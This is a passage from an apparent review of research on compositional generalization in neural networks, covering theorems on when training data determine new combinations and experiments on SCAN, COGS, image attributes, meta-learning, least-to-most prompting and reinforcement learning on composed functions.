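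The theorem therefore describes a limit of kernel models, not of neural networks in general. Even with feature learning, however, the same kind of small network still relied on the shortcut in the hardest context task. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that kernel models fall short on tasks with several levels of structure, where a network has to adapt its features to the data.

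### When the training data settle the answer

Success can be guaranteed only if the data determine the right answer. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) gives an exact test of whether they do for a simple model of relations. The model assigns each object $a$ a position $\mathbf{x}_a$ and each relation $r$ a displacement $\mathbf{r}$. It learns that relation $r$ leads from $a$ to $b$ by adjusting these vectors until $\mathbf{x}_a + \mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x}_b$.

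Suppose the relations are a step east, a step north and a diagonal step that does both at once. The model can learn how they are connected from three facts about the same places:

$$\mathbf{x}_a + \mathbf{r}_{\text{east}} = \mathbf{x}_b,\qquad \mathbf{x}_b + \mathbf{r}_{\text{north}} = \mathbf{x}_c,\qquad \mathbf{x}_a + \mathbf{r}_{\text{diagonal}} = \mathbf{x}_c.$$

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives $\mathbf{r}_{\text{east}} + \mathbf{r}_{\text{north}} = \mathbf{r}_{\text{diagonal}}$. Rydel proves that the data determine such a law exactly when it follows from the training equations by adding and subtracting multiples of them. If the diagonal steps in training connect only places that the other steps never reach, the law does not follow. In that case, the model can fit every training fact and still be wrong about new diagonal steps, however long it trains.

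Adding one fact can supply the missing link. In Rydel's experiments, models without this fact got between 3% and 11% of the new combinations right. When the fact was added and training continued for 2,000 more passes through the data, a one-layer model got 77% right and deeper models got 100%. However, Rydel's models are linear and have addition built into their representation of relations. A network that has to learn a suitable representation may need much more evidence.

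### A guarantee for composed images

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow more complicated parts. Their main example is a network that draws a picture of two simple shapes, given the position, shape, size and colour of each. They assume that the correct picture has the form

$$f(z_1,z_2) = C(\varphi_1(z_1), \varphi_2(z_2)),$$

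where $z_1$ and $z_2$ describe the two shapes, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ draw them separately, and $C$ combines the drawings, for instance by placing one in front of the other. A network that fits the training distribution perfectly will draw every new combination correctly if these conditions hold:

- The network has the correct $C$ built in and has to learn only $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$.
- Every description of each shape that can occur in the test also occurs somewhere in training.
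- Training shows each shape with enough different partners to reveal every part of it. A shape in the background, for example, must not always have the same area hidden.
- The functions are smooth, and the network's separate drawings are correct for at least one training example.

The proof is easiest to follow when $C$ adds the two drawings. If the first description changes slightly and the second stays the same, any change in the picture must come from $\varphi_1$. The training data therefore determine how $\varphi_1$ changes at every description, and knowing its value at one description is enough to work out its value at all the others. When one shape can hide another, a single picture may not show all these changes, so each shape must appear with several others in training.

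To test the theorem, Wiedemer and colleagues mostly trained on pictures in which one shape varied freely while the other kept a standard form. The front shape had two standard forms so that it would not always hide the one behind. They scored the drawings by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect drawings and 0 for a network that always draws the average picture.

| Network and training pictures | $R^2$, familiar kinds of combinations | $R^2$, all combinations |
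|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one shape in standard form | 0.95 | −0.50 |
| Network with $C$ built in, same pictures | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| $C$ built in, some descriptions missing | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| $C$ built in, shapes always overlapping heavily | 0.87 | 0.59 |

The ordinary network scored 0.93 when it trained on random combinations, so it could draw such pictures. It had all the information about the separate shapes but did not learn to combine them. When some descriptions were missing, the network with $C$ built in made its errors exactly where they were missing.

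The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In one version, the network also determined how transparent each shape was. No training set can satisfy the third condition for this version, but the network still scored 0.98 on all combinations.

The strongest assumption is that the designer knows $C$. This is reasonable for overlapping objects or instruments in a recording, but Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that for language the network would have to learn $C$. They also assume that the network receives a correct description of each part, and they give no bound on the errors of a network that fits the training data only approximately. A built-in $C$ also limits what a network can learn. If $C$ only adds, for example, the network can't learn the team task even when the training data include every pair of players.

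Other theorems relax or replace some of these assumptions. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows more complex interactions between concepts and proves that pairs of texts and images can reveal the hierarchy of concepts. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves that if representations are linearly factored, seeing each value in two combinations can be enough to generalize to unseen ones.

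### Local witnesses in reasoning

Written reasoning is harder to analyse because its parts are not given in advance. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) model a written solution as the visible result of hidden choices at several levels. These choices include which skill to use, such as substituting one expression into another, and what to apply it to, such as the result of an earlier step. Higher-level choices limit the choices below them.

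Their theorem about new problems depends on what they call local witnesses. Take a hidden choice $U$ and the higher-level choices that directly limit it. If those have the values $v$, let

$$W_U(v) = \{u : \text{some training problem combines } U=u \text{ with } v\}.$$

A new problem meets the condition if, for every choice in its solution, the required value $u$ is in $W_U(v)$. This means the whole solution need not appear in the training data, but every small piece of it must, including how neighbouring choices fit together. A model that has learned all these pieces can then assemble the solution without contradiction.

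The theorem's guarantee depends on what counts as a piece. If a model describes a blue circle in two words, the colour limits only the first word and the shape only the second, so training on blue squares and red circles provides all the pieces. But if the model must give a single answer that depends on both colour and shape, the piece contains both, and it never appeared in training. The theorem then offers no guarantee, though an additive model might still answer correctly.

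Most of the difficulty therefore lies in learning the right pieces. A second theorem by Kong and colleagues gives conditions under which the distribution of written solutions determines the hidden choices, apart from their names. For example, each choice must leave a visible sign that depends on it alone, and different values of a choice must have different visible effects. These conditions are hard to check for real text. Even when they hold, the theorem shows only that the right pieces can be recovered in principle, not that a transformer will find them during training.

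Kong and colleagues also ran experiments with an 8-billion-parameter language model and 24 functions that transform strings. They gave the model the functions' names but not their definitions. After fine-tuning on solutions with three functions in a row, the model solved 4.8% of problems that combined four functions in new ways. They then continued with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct final answers. Practice on single functions raised accuracy to 14.8%, while the same number of training steps on three-function problems raised it to 42.6%.

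This fits the idea that a model has to be trained on how pieces connect as well as on the pieces themselves. But the three-function problems also gave the model practice with longer solutions, so the result does not test the theorem directly. A more direct test would keep solution length constant and vary only which neighbouring functions appeared together in training.

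## Experiments that vary training data and model size

A network might fail on new combinations because its training data contained too few examples or too few kinds of combination, because it is too small, or because the output notation is unsuitable. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one and keeping the others fixed. Most of these experiments again use small networks and artificial data.

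Adding training data can mean adding more examples of the same combinations or adding new combinations. In the colour-and-shape example, more pictures of the old combinations would leave the network's answer for a blue circle as uncertain as before. Pictures of green squares, green circles and red triangles, however, would be evidence that colours and shapes combine freely.

### More pictures and more combinations

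Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied these separately. They used two attributes, such as colour and shape, with $n$ values each, giving $n^2$ possible combinations. Each value occurred in $k$ training combinations, so training covered $nk$ combinations in total. Each combination had many pictures that differed in other ways, such as the object's position. A residual network, trained from scratch, had to name the value of each attribute.

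The experimenters stopped training when test-set accuracy was highest. This is normally bad practice, but it means that stopping too early can't explain the failures here, though it partly explained those on COGS.

Uselis and colleagues report that networks trained with three values per attribute and two combinations per value were nearly perfect on familiar combinations, but their accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on unseen ones. Accuracy in recognizing coloured handwritten digits fell by about 78%, but in every dataset, accuracy on at least one attribute fell by no more than 17%. A network would produce this uneven loss if it used the easier attribute as a shortcut to the harder one.

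Training on four times as many pictures of the same combinations made little difference, and accuracy on new combinations remained 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones.

This test was extreme because each value appeared in only one combination. If every red object is a square and every blue object is a circle, a network can name the colour from the shape without making a mistake in training, so adding more such pictures cannot correct it. The result is clear for this case, but it is weaker evidence about how much extra pictures help when each value appears in several combinations.

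More varied training data did raise accuracy on new combinations, both when the experimenters increased $k$ with $n$ fixed and when they increased $n$, left out one combination per value and kept the total number of pictures the same. In both experiments the training set also covered a larger share of the grid, so the results do not show whether the number of values matters apart from coverage.

The networks' internal vectors changed as coverage grew:

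| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of linear probes | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | About 100% | 60% to 80% |
| Above 75% | About 100% | Above 90% on most sets of pictures |

Uselis and colleagues trained the probes on all combinations, including those missing from the network's training data. In the middle row, the vectors therefore contained the right information, but the network's own classifier often got new combinations wrong. The representation became close to linearly factored (a sum of one vector for each value) only with high coverage.

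### When two combinations per value are enough

If the vectors are exact sums, as Uselis and colleagues proved, two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to get all the others right. Here is a grid with three colours and three shapes:

| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Training | Training | New |
| Blue | New | Training | Training |
| Green | Training | New | Training |

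Write $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ for the vectors for red and green, and $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{t}$ for those for square and triangle. Taking the red square, subtracting the green square and adding the green triangle gives the red triangle:

$$(\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{s}) - (\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}) + (\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{t}) = \mathbf{r}+\mathbf{t}.$$

Suppose a linear classifier has learned to output 1 for red objects and 0 for all others. Its outputs for the three training combinations are 1, 0 and 0, so its output for the red triangle must be 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. Similarly, the blue square equals the blue circle minus the red circle plus the red square, so its output is 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. With ten values per attribute, the outputs for 20 combinations would determine the outputs for the other 80.

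The proof assumes that the vectors for the values are sufficiently independent of one another, which is impossible when the space has too few dimensions for the number of values. The training combinations must also link all the values. If red and blue occur only with squares and circles, and green and yellow only with triangles and stars, every value can appear in two combinations, but adding and subtracting the vectors for those combinations cannot produce the vector for a red triangle.

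The theorem also does not explain how a network develops such a representation. In the experiments, networks needed far more than two combinations per value to develop one. Large pretrained models partly had it. Uselis and colleagues applied the two-combination method to the vectors of CLIP and of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. In every set of pictures, the best model scored above 90% on some attributes, but no model was perfect. CLIP was best on colours, and DINOv2 was best on properties such as shape and orientation.

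Classifiers trained on these models' vectors still improved when their training data included more combinations. Natural data may not contain enough combinations. LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, has few or no examples of many plausible pairs, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple".

### More tasks and larger networks

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They built families of tasks from $M$ modules, of which each task combines up to $K$. In their main family, each module is a matrix $\Theta_k$, and a task turns an input $x$ into the output

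$$f_z(x) = \Omega\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k z_k\,\Theta_k\,x\Big).$$

The weight $z_k$ is zero if the task leaves out module $k$, and otherwise lies between 0.5 and 1. The matrix $\Omega$ is the same for every task. An ordinary fully connected network receives $x$ and a description of the task, and predicts the output. The test tasks use new combinations of modules that appeared in training.

Performance on these tasks improved as the number of modules and training tasks increased. The number of training tasks a network needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks also did better when they had enough data, even though a larger network can also memorize more. Redhardt and colleagues found the same trends in a simple grid world, where each task rewarded a different mixture of goals.

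The form of the task description had little effect on accuracy. The six kinds tested included the weights $z_k$ themselves, a sentence naming the modules, a scrambled code, and a few worked examples. With 16 modules combined three at a time, $R^2$ on new tasks was between 0.95 and 1.00 for all six, although some needed a larger network.

A theorem helps explain why size and composition can go together. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a fully connected network can compute every task in such a family to within an error $\varepsilon$ using a number of units of order

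$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}} + M.$$

For a fixed error, the network needs to grow only in proportion to the number of modules. Doubling the modules from 16 to 32 therefore requires at most about twice as many units. The number of ways to choose three modules rises from 560 to 4,960, so a network that stored each choice separately would need almost nine times as much capacity. With enough modules, the general solution needs less capacity than storing every choice. The theorem proves only that this solution exists, and whether training is guaranteed to find it remains an open question.

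The networks could not handle a module that never appeared in training, and they did noticeably worse when some modules were rare. Making a few modules especially common did no harm. The networks also failed when the modules fell into groups that never appeared together in a training task. Redhardt and colleagues prove that several different task families can then produce identical training data, so a learner cannot tell which family is correct. The red triangle in the grid with two separate blocks poses the same problem.

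In networks that generalized well, a linear probe could recover the current task's modules from the internal vectors. Across different amounts of training data, how well the probe recovered the modules accounted for at least 94% of the variation in generalization. Networks that failed to generalize lost this information in their deeper layers, even when they received the list of modules as input.

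Redhardt and colleagues found a weaker relationship of the same kind in four image generators, using prompts such as a panda with melons for eyes, wearing a Hawaiian shirt. The generators succeeded more often on the kinds of prompt whose parts a probe could recover. These are correlations, and a difficult prompt might lower both the probe's accuracy and the quality of the picture.

### What the two papers mean by scaling

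The titles of these papers seem to contradict each other because the papers use "scaling" for different things. Uselis and colleagues found that adding more pictures of the same combinations did not help. Redhardt and colleagues added new tasks, which are new combinations of modules. This increases $n$ and fills in more cells of the grid, which Uselis and colleagues also found to help. Both papers conclude that the training set has to cover the combinations well enough.

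The two papers differ in how much coverage was enough. The image classifiers needed more than three-quarters of all combinations to reach 90% accuracy on most sets of pictures, while Redhardt and colleagues withheld 99% or more of the tasks in some experiments. One possible reason is that even a small share of a huge family of tasks is a large number. For example, 1% of 100,000 is 1,000. Another is that the image classifier has to learn from pixels which features count as colour and which as shape, while the other network receives an unambiguous description of the task. Neither paper tests these explanations against each other.

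### More verbs in SCAN

Extra words can have a similar effect in text. In SCAN's "add jump" split, "jump" occurs in training only on its own. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, added new verbs to the training set, such as "swim" and "clap", which work just like "walk". They removed other examples so that the training set did not grow, and left the single "jump" example and the test unchanged. As they added verbs, the accuracy of both LSTMs and transformers rose to nearly 100%.

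A network can learn each verb separately when there are only three besides "jump", but when there are a hundred, a general rule for verbs is much simpler. The internal vectors support this explanation. As the number of verbs increased, the vector for "jump" moved closer to those for the other verbs, whereas Lake and Baroni had found it far from them.

The added verbs have to appear in enough commands. In one version with a large vocabulary, a tenth of the verbs had 500 longer commands each, but most of the others had only one, and the networks did poorly.

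Patel and colleagues also tested whether "jump" had been harder than "turn left" because its output symbol appears in only one training output. When they changed the correct output for "jump" from `JUMP` to `WALK`, a transformer's accuracy became almost perfect, although the word "jump" still appeared only once in training. Much of the original difficulty evidently came from having to use an unfamiliar output symbol in new places.

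A network could also lose what it had learned from varied data. Patel and colleagues trained a transformer on 50 verbs and then on the original SCAN data, which has three. The network generalized very poorly when the second round of training could change all the weights, but almost perfectly when it could change only the layers that represent individual input and output words. The network already had a general rule for verbs and only needed to learn that "jump" was a verb.

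On the original SCAN data, larger transformers generalized worse than smaller ones, although all were close to perfect on a random split. Adding verbs reduced this disadvantage. This fits Redhardt and colleagues' finding that larger networks do better if they have enough data. In a small training set with little variety, extra capacity may mostly make memorization easier.

In *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization* (2023), Zhou, Jiang and Bansal extended these experiments to other splits and to GeoQuery, a set of human-written questions that a network translates into database queries. They enlarged each training set by adding versions of its examples with new words.

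| Training set | SCAN, "jump" | SCAN, "around right" | GeoQuery, one of two splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5% | 19.9% | 42.4% |
| 2 times as large | 77.4% | 73.0% | 45.9% |
| 20 times as large | 99.7% | 99.4% | 47.9% |
| 200 times as large | 99.9% | 99.0% | 45.7% |

These training sets have both more words and more examples. To separate the two effects, Zhou and colleagues built a set with the vocabulary of the 20-times-larger set but only as many examples as the twice-as-large set. Accuracy on "around right" rose from 73% to 96%, so the larger vocabulary explains most of the gain there. On GeoQuery, accuracy fell from 46% to 44%. Real questions vary in more than their vocabulary, and spreading the same number of examples over more words leaves fewer for each word.

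When Zhou and colleagues repeated the same GeoQuery examples more often in training, accuracy on this split fell from 42% to 25%. They suggest that repetition makes it easier to memorize whole examples, so the model doesn't need to learn how the parts combine.

### New kinds of phrase in COGS

Adding verbs to the training data helps models handle a new verb, which is lexical generalization. Structural generalization is harder in COGS, and transformers fail on sentences like "The cake on the table burned", whose subject is a noun modified by a prepositional phrase. Nouns modified this way occur only as objects in the training data.

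Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, attributed the failure to the networks. To test whether the logical notation was responsible, they replaced the formulas in COGS with grammatical trees in one version and with lists of word classes, such as noun and verb, in another. The networks still did well on familiar structures with new words and badly on new structures, while systems with built-in grammatical structure did well on both. The numbering of variables in the formulas therefore can't be the whole explanation. A lack of variety in the training data could still explain the failure, because the sentences were the same as in COGS.

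In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts argued that the notation and the word order were largely responsible for the failure. They inserted filler words such as "um" and moved some phrases to the front, as in "The box in the tent Emma was sold." This varied the position of phrases like "on the plate", and therefore the numbers assigned to their variables. According to Moisio and colleagues, these changes raised accuracy from 0% to 20.5%.

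Wu and colleagues also added phrases such as "a man painting the spaceship" in both subjects and objects, which raised accuracy to 24.7%. In a further version, the formulas represented "painting" the same way as prepositions such as "on", and accuracy reached 82.7%.

Moisio and colleagues suspected that the new phrases had helped for another reason. If the network only needed to see longer phrases at the start of a sentence, it should be enough to add the "painting" phrases to subjects. They repeated the experiment and added this version:

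| Where the "painting" phrases occur in training | Own symbol in the formulas | Same symbol as prepositions |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (original COGS) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Subjects only | 0.2% | 81.8% |
| Subjects and objects | 32.0% | 83.8% |

When the new kind of phrase had its own symbol, it barely helped unless it also appeared in objects, where the network already knew phrases like "the cake on the plate". Sharing a context is evidence that the two kinds of phrase are interchangeable, so the network could infer that if one kind can be a subject, the other can too. This resembles the substitutions that Chang and colleagues use to define coverage. The 32% is an average over runs with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, but it is still far above 0.2%.

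When the formulas used the same symbol for "painting" and for prepositions, subjects alone were enough. The shared symbol made "painting" equivalent to a preposition for the network, so the test no longer required a new structure.

### Type diversity

Moisio and colleagues propose that networks generalize to phrases built in a new way when they have seen phrases of the same type built in many other ways. They call this variety "type diversity" and measure it by counting the different ways. For example, "a cat", "a cat on a mat" and "a cat chasing a mouse" are noun phrases built in three ways. Replacing "cat" with "dog" adds another example but no type diversity, because the phrase is still built the same way.

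To test the idea, they rebuilt COGS with a slightly different notation and added new kinds of phrase one after another. No training set had a prepositional phrase in a subject. Each accuracy is an average over 12 training runs.

| Added to the training set (each row keeps the earlier additions) | Accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects |
|---|---|
| Only more sentences of the old kinds | 1.7% |
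| "Painting" phrases in subjects | 6.2% |
| "Painting" phrases in objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, as in "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two artificial kinds of phrase | 92.4% |

The first row is a control for the amount of data. The additions made the training set larger, so Moisio and colleagues also swapped words in existing sentences to enlarge the original set by 60%. Accuracy fell from 2.1% to 1.7%, so the extra data alone did not help.

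The verb tenses also help test the hypothesis. They add variety to the sentences but not to the noun phrases, so the hypothesis predicts no real gain. The observed increase of four points was well within the variation between runs.

The last row is weaker evidence than the others that variety matters. The artificial phrases, such as "the dog a2 a deck", have the same structure as "the dog on a deck" and differ mainly in their symbols, so they may have helped because they were so similar to the test phrases. The rise to about 70% with natural phrases is better evidence.

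Moisio and colleagues made 120 versions of SCAN, all with the same test set and nearly all with about the same amount of training data. They varied the number of verbs, of verb phrases such as "jump opposite right", and of patterns for combining several verb phrases. For all three, accuracy on new items was at most about 3% when the training set had little variety and rose to between 60% and 90% when it had more. New structures were no harder to learn than new verbs when the training set had a similar variety of each.

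In SCAN, however, a single word such as "opposite" marks each structure, which may make it easier to recognize than structures in English. Increasing one type of diversity could also reduce the benefit of another. With 90 extra verbs, accuracy on "jump" fell from 93% to 76% as more kinds of verb phrase were added, because the fixed number of examples had to cover more kinds.

Factors other than diversity also mattered. On SLOG, a larger set of structural tests in the style of COGS, all the changes together raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%. Accuracy on one kind of nested sentence rose from near zero to around 80%, but accuracy on relative clauses in subjects reached only 1.8%. The order of terms in the formulas also had a large effect on some questions, which supports part of Wu and colleagues' argument about notation.

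### Why compound divergence can go up with accuracy

In the altered SCAN datasets, accuracy rose with compound divergence (correlations between 0.89 and 0.96), whereas Keysers and colleagues had found that accuracy fell as divergence rose on CFQ. These results can both be true because compound divergence increases when the training and test distributions move apart for any reason.

If the training and test sets share only one compound, A, the divergence between them is $1 - p^{0.1}q^{0.9}$, where $p$ is A's share of the training set and $q$ is its share of the test set.

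| | A's share of training | A's share of the test | Share of the test that is new | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| More variety in training | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| More new compounds in the test | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.88 |

Adding many other compounds to the training set increases the compound divergence between the training and test sets, because the compounds they share become rarer in training. This doesn't make the test harder, and the added compounds may even teach the network the rule it needs. Putting more new compounds in the test also increases divergence, but it does make the test harder. Moisio and colleagues changed the training set and kept the test fixed. On CFQ, higher divergence mostly meant that the test contained more unfamiliar compounds.

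The two experiments also differed in atom divergence, which Keysers and colleagues kept close to zero but which increases with every new verb or structure in the altered SCAN sets. The new result therefore does not overturn the finding on CFQ, but it does show that compound divergence is not a general measure of how hard a test is.

### Whether tests of new structures are fair

Some tests may demand a generalization that the training data do not support. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Cases and colleagues (2019) proposed a formal standard for fair training sets. They imagine a simple learner that memorizes what each operation does to each kind of input it has seen, then applies these memorized results step by step. A training set is fair if this learner would get the whole test right.

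By this standard, testing "hedgehog" as an object is fair because the learner has already seen other simple noun phrases as objects, but testing "The cake on the table burned" is unfair because the learner has no entry for a subject like "the cake on the table".

Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, defend this distinction. According to Moisio and colleagues, Jabbar and colleagues made a lexical test harder by making the test word behave less like others of its class, and made the structural test easier by adding examples of the missing structure to the training set. Pretrained language models, which have seen that structure in ordinary English, had no trouble with the structural test. Jabbar and colleagues conclude that the structural test in COGS is not well-posed.

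Moisio and colleagues reply that these results show only that the structural test is harder than the lexical one. They accept that meeting Geiger's condition is enough to make a test fair, but deny that a fair test has to meet it. If it did, they argue, nobody could ever expect a network to generalize to a new structure.

Their own experiments best support this position. None of their training sets on the rebuilt COGS data had a prepositional phrase in a subject, so Geiger's learner would still fail on every test sentence that has one. But the transformer got about 70% of these sentences right after training on enough other natural phrases. Training data can therefore support a generalization without containing an example of every operation on every kind of input.

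But the same experiments support part of Jabbar and colleagues' case. The original COGS data contains so few kinds of noun phrase that failure on it is weak evidence against transformers. Even a system that uses grammatical operations can fail on such data. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) describes one that got every lexical case in COGS right but scored 0% on prepositional phrases in subjects. Its training data showed how to attach these phrases only on the object side of the verb.

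### Right answers for the wrong reason

A network that succeeds on new combinations may still not have learned the parts the experimenters had in mind. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, built a network whose final step they could inspect directly. Given a picture of one coloured object on a black canvas, the network has to produce the picture that results from an action. The action moves the object six pixels left or up in one task, and rotates it by 90 or 180 degrees in the other.

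Two shapes, two colours and two actions make eight combinations. The training set contains one combination and the three that differ from it in a single respect. The hardest test uses the combination that differs from the first in all three respects. Only a completely correct picture counts as right.

Most of the standard networks learned the training combinations perfectly but failed on new ones. On the easier of the two tests with new combinations, the convolutional network usually drew the right object but moved it in the wrong direction, because it had tied the action to the object's appearance. A transformer got about 40% of these pictures right, but none of the standard networks, including the transformer, got any right on the harder test.

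One of the networks that Dimitriadis and Samothrakis designed got 100% on both tests of new combinations in the movement task. It makes the new picture by copying whole rows and columns of pixels from the old one, so the researchers could trace where every pixel came from. They found that it moved much of the black background as well as the object, rather than finding the object and moving only that. The extra movement isn't visible because black pixels replace other black pixels. In the rotation task, where copying rows and columns is a poor strategy, the network failed on the hardest test.

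Dimitriadis and Samothrakis conclude that the network succeeded because of a bias they had built in, not because it had discovered objects and actions as reusable parts. The failure on rotation only weakly supports this, because a network that can move only whole rows and columns cannot, in general, turn an object by 90 degrees, even if it represents the object perfectly. Moving the whole picture is also a sensible general rule for the movement task, because it works for any shape and colour.

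The copied pixels are better evidence because they show that a network can get every new combination right without separating the object from its background. Accuracy on that task could not have shown this.

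## Training methods and current large models

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis designed a network whose structure happened to suit one task. Other researchers keep a standard transformer and change how they train it, or write a program that divides a problem and gives the model one piece at a time. When a program divides the problem and reassembles the pieces, a high score isn't evidence that the network itself has learned to recombine them.

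### Practice on many small languages

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used meta-learning to train the transformer that Goodale and Mascarenhas later tested. In meta-learning, a network practises on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Each of the 100,000 training tasks had its own invented language, with four words for coloured discs and three for operations on them. For each task, the network received 14 example strings with their answers and had to interpret ten others. Because the words changed meaning from task to task, the network had to work out each meaning from the examples instead of memorizing it.

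In the language of the final test, "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue:

| String | What the operation does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| dax fep | "Fep" repeats the disc before it three times | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | "Blicket" alternates its two neighbours | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | "Kiki" swaps the two sides | blue red |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | "Blicket" applies first, then "kiki" | blue green red green |

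Twenty-five people learned this language from the same 14 examples, then interpreted ten new strings and got 80.7% right. The best network from ten training runs got every string right when it gave its most probable answer, and 82.4% right when it sampled answers according to their probabilities. On strings whose answers were longer than any in the examples, people got 72.5% right and the network got 77.8% right when sampling.

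The close match in overall accuracy comes partly from the training, in which Lake and Baroni replaced some of the correct answers with typical human mistakes, at about the rate people made them. The kinds of mistake matched less well. Translating word for word, as if every word stood for a disc, accounted for 56% of the network's errors and 24% of people's. A symbolic model that knew the correct grammar and had the same human biases predicted people's answers to this test just as well. So the experiment is good evidence that a standard network can be as systematic as people on such a task, but weak evidence that people do it the same way.

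For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni made the practice tasks by reassigning meanings among words of the same type, so that "jump" might mean `WALK` in one task and `LOOK` in the next.

| Test | Same transformer, ordinary training | After meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "add jump" | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| COGS, lexical cases | 93.9% | 99.1% |

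These are near-perfect scores on tests that earlier networks had failed. But swapping the meanings of "jump" and "walk" also gives the network information that the original training data lacked, namely that the two words are interchangeable. The extra verbs that Patel and colleagues added to SCAN had a similar effect.

The method scored 0% on SCAN's length split and on all three structural cases in COGS. Lake and Baroni explain that it works when the new task resembles the practice tasks, even if the strings within it are new, but does not by itself extend to unfamiliar kinds of tasks. The iid assumption now applies to whole tasks instead of single examples. Consistent with this, Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network could not reliably learn numbers of repetitions that were missing from its practice tasks.

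Meta-learning also worked in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, where a network trained on many tasks handled combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. Like people, it did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

### Prompts that split a command

In 2022, researchers at Google used least-to-most prompting to get a pretrained language model to solve SCAN without further training. The model first breaks a command such as "jump around left twice after walk" into simpler ones: "walk", "jump around left" and "jump around left twice". It then translates these in order, with its earlier answers included in the prompt, so each new command adds only one step. With 14 worked examples, the model got about 99% of the length split right, compared with 16% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. A version for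 CFQ, published the same year, set a new record with 1% of the usual training data.

The worked examples showed the model where to split a command, so people had supplied part of the grammar. The model still had to apply the method to new commands, and it did this much better than the networks of 2018. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, count this method among the early ones that let a fixed model handle harder or longer problems by giving each call only a small local task.

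It is unclear how new the commands were to the model. A network trained from scratch on SCAN's "add jump" split has no examples of "jump twice" in its training data, but a pretrained model's data includes a large part of the internet, where the phrase is ordinary English. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this problem combination leakage. SCAN had also been public for several years by 2022, so its examples may have been in the pretraining data. The comparison between the two prompting methods is still informative, because both used the same pretrained model. But the 99% score is much weaker evidence of generalization to new combinations than it would be for a network trained from scratch.

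### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the outcomes of its own attempts. In a common version, the model writes several answers to one problem, and a program gives each answer a reward $r_i$, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all have the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from.

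Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, such as by removing vowels or reversing the order of characters, and gave them meaningless names such as `func_16`. The pretraining data could not have paired these names with these meanings, which largely rules out leakage.

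Training had two stages. First, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved problems that each showed the definition of a single function. The experimenters removed the definitions and trained the model on the problems with its correct solutions, so that it learned what each function name meant. In the second stage, the model trained on combinations of some of the functions, such as `func_2(func_16(x))`, without seeing their definitions. The test used combinations of the other functions, which the model had trained on only individually.

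| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Supervised training on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% | Not given |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% to 30% | About 15% |

Training on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, so the failures in the first row were not caused by an inability to compute the individual functions. An AI model sorted the errors on three-function problems and classed more than half of the answers as ignoring the combination altogether, for instance by computing only one function. This error disappeared after reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, and most of the remaining mistakes were slips in computing a single function.

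Accuracy still fell quickly with the number of functions composed. If the model's 64% accuracy on pairs meant that it applied each function correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it should have solved 51% of three-function problems and 41% of four-function problems. It did much worse. Each step may be harder in longer chains, because some of the functions double the string or insert characters.

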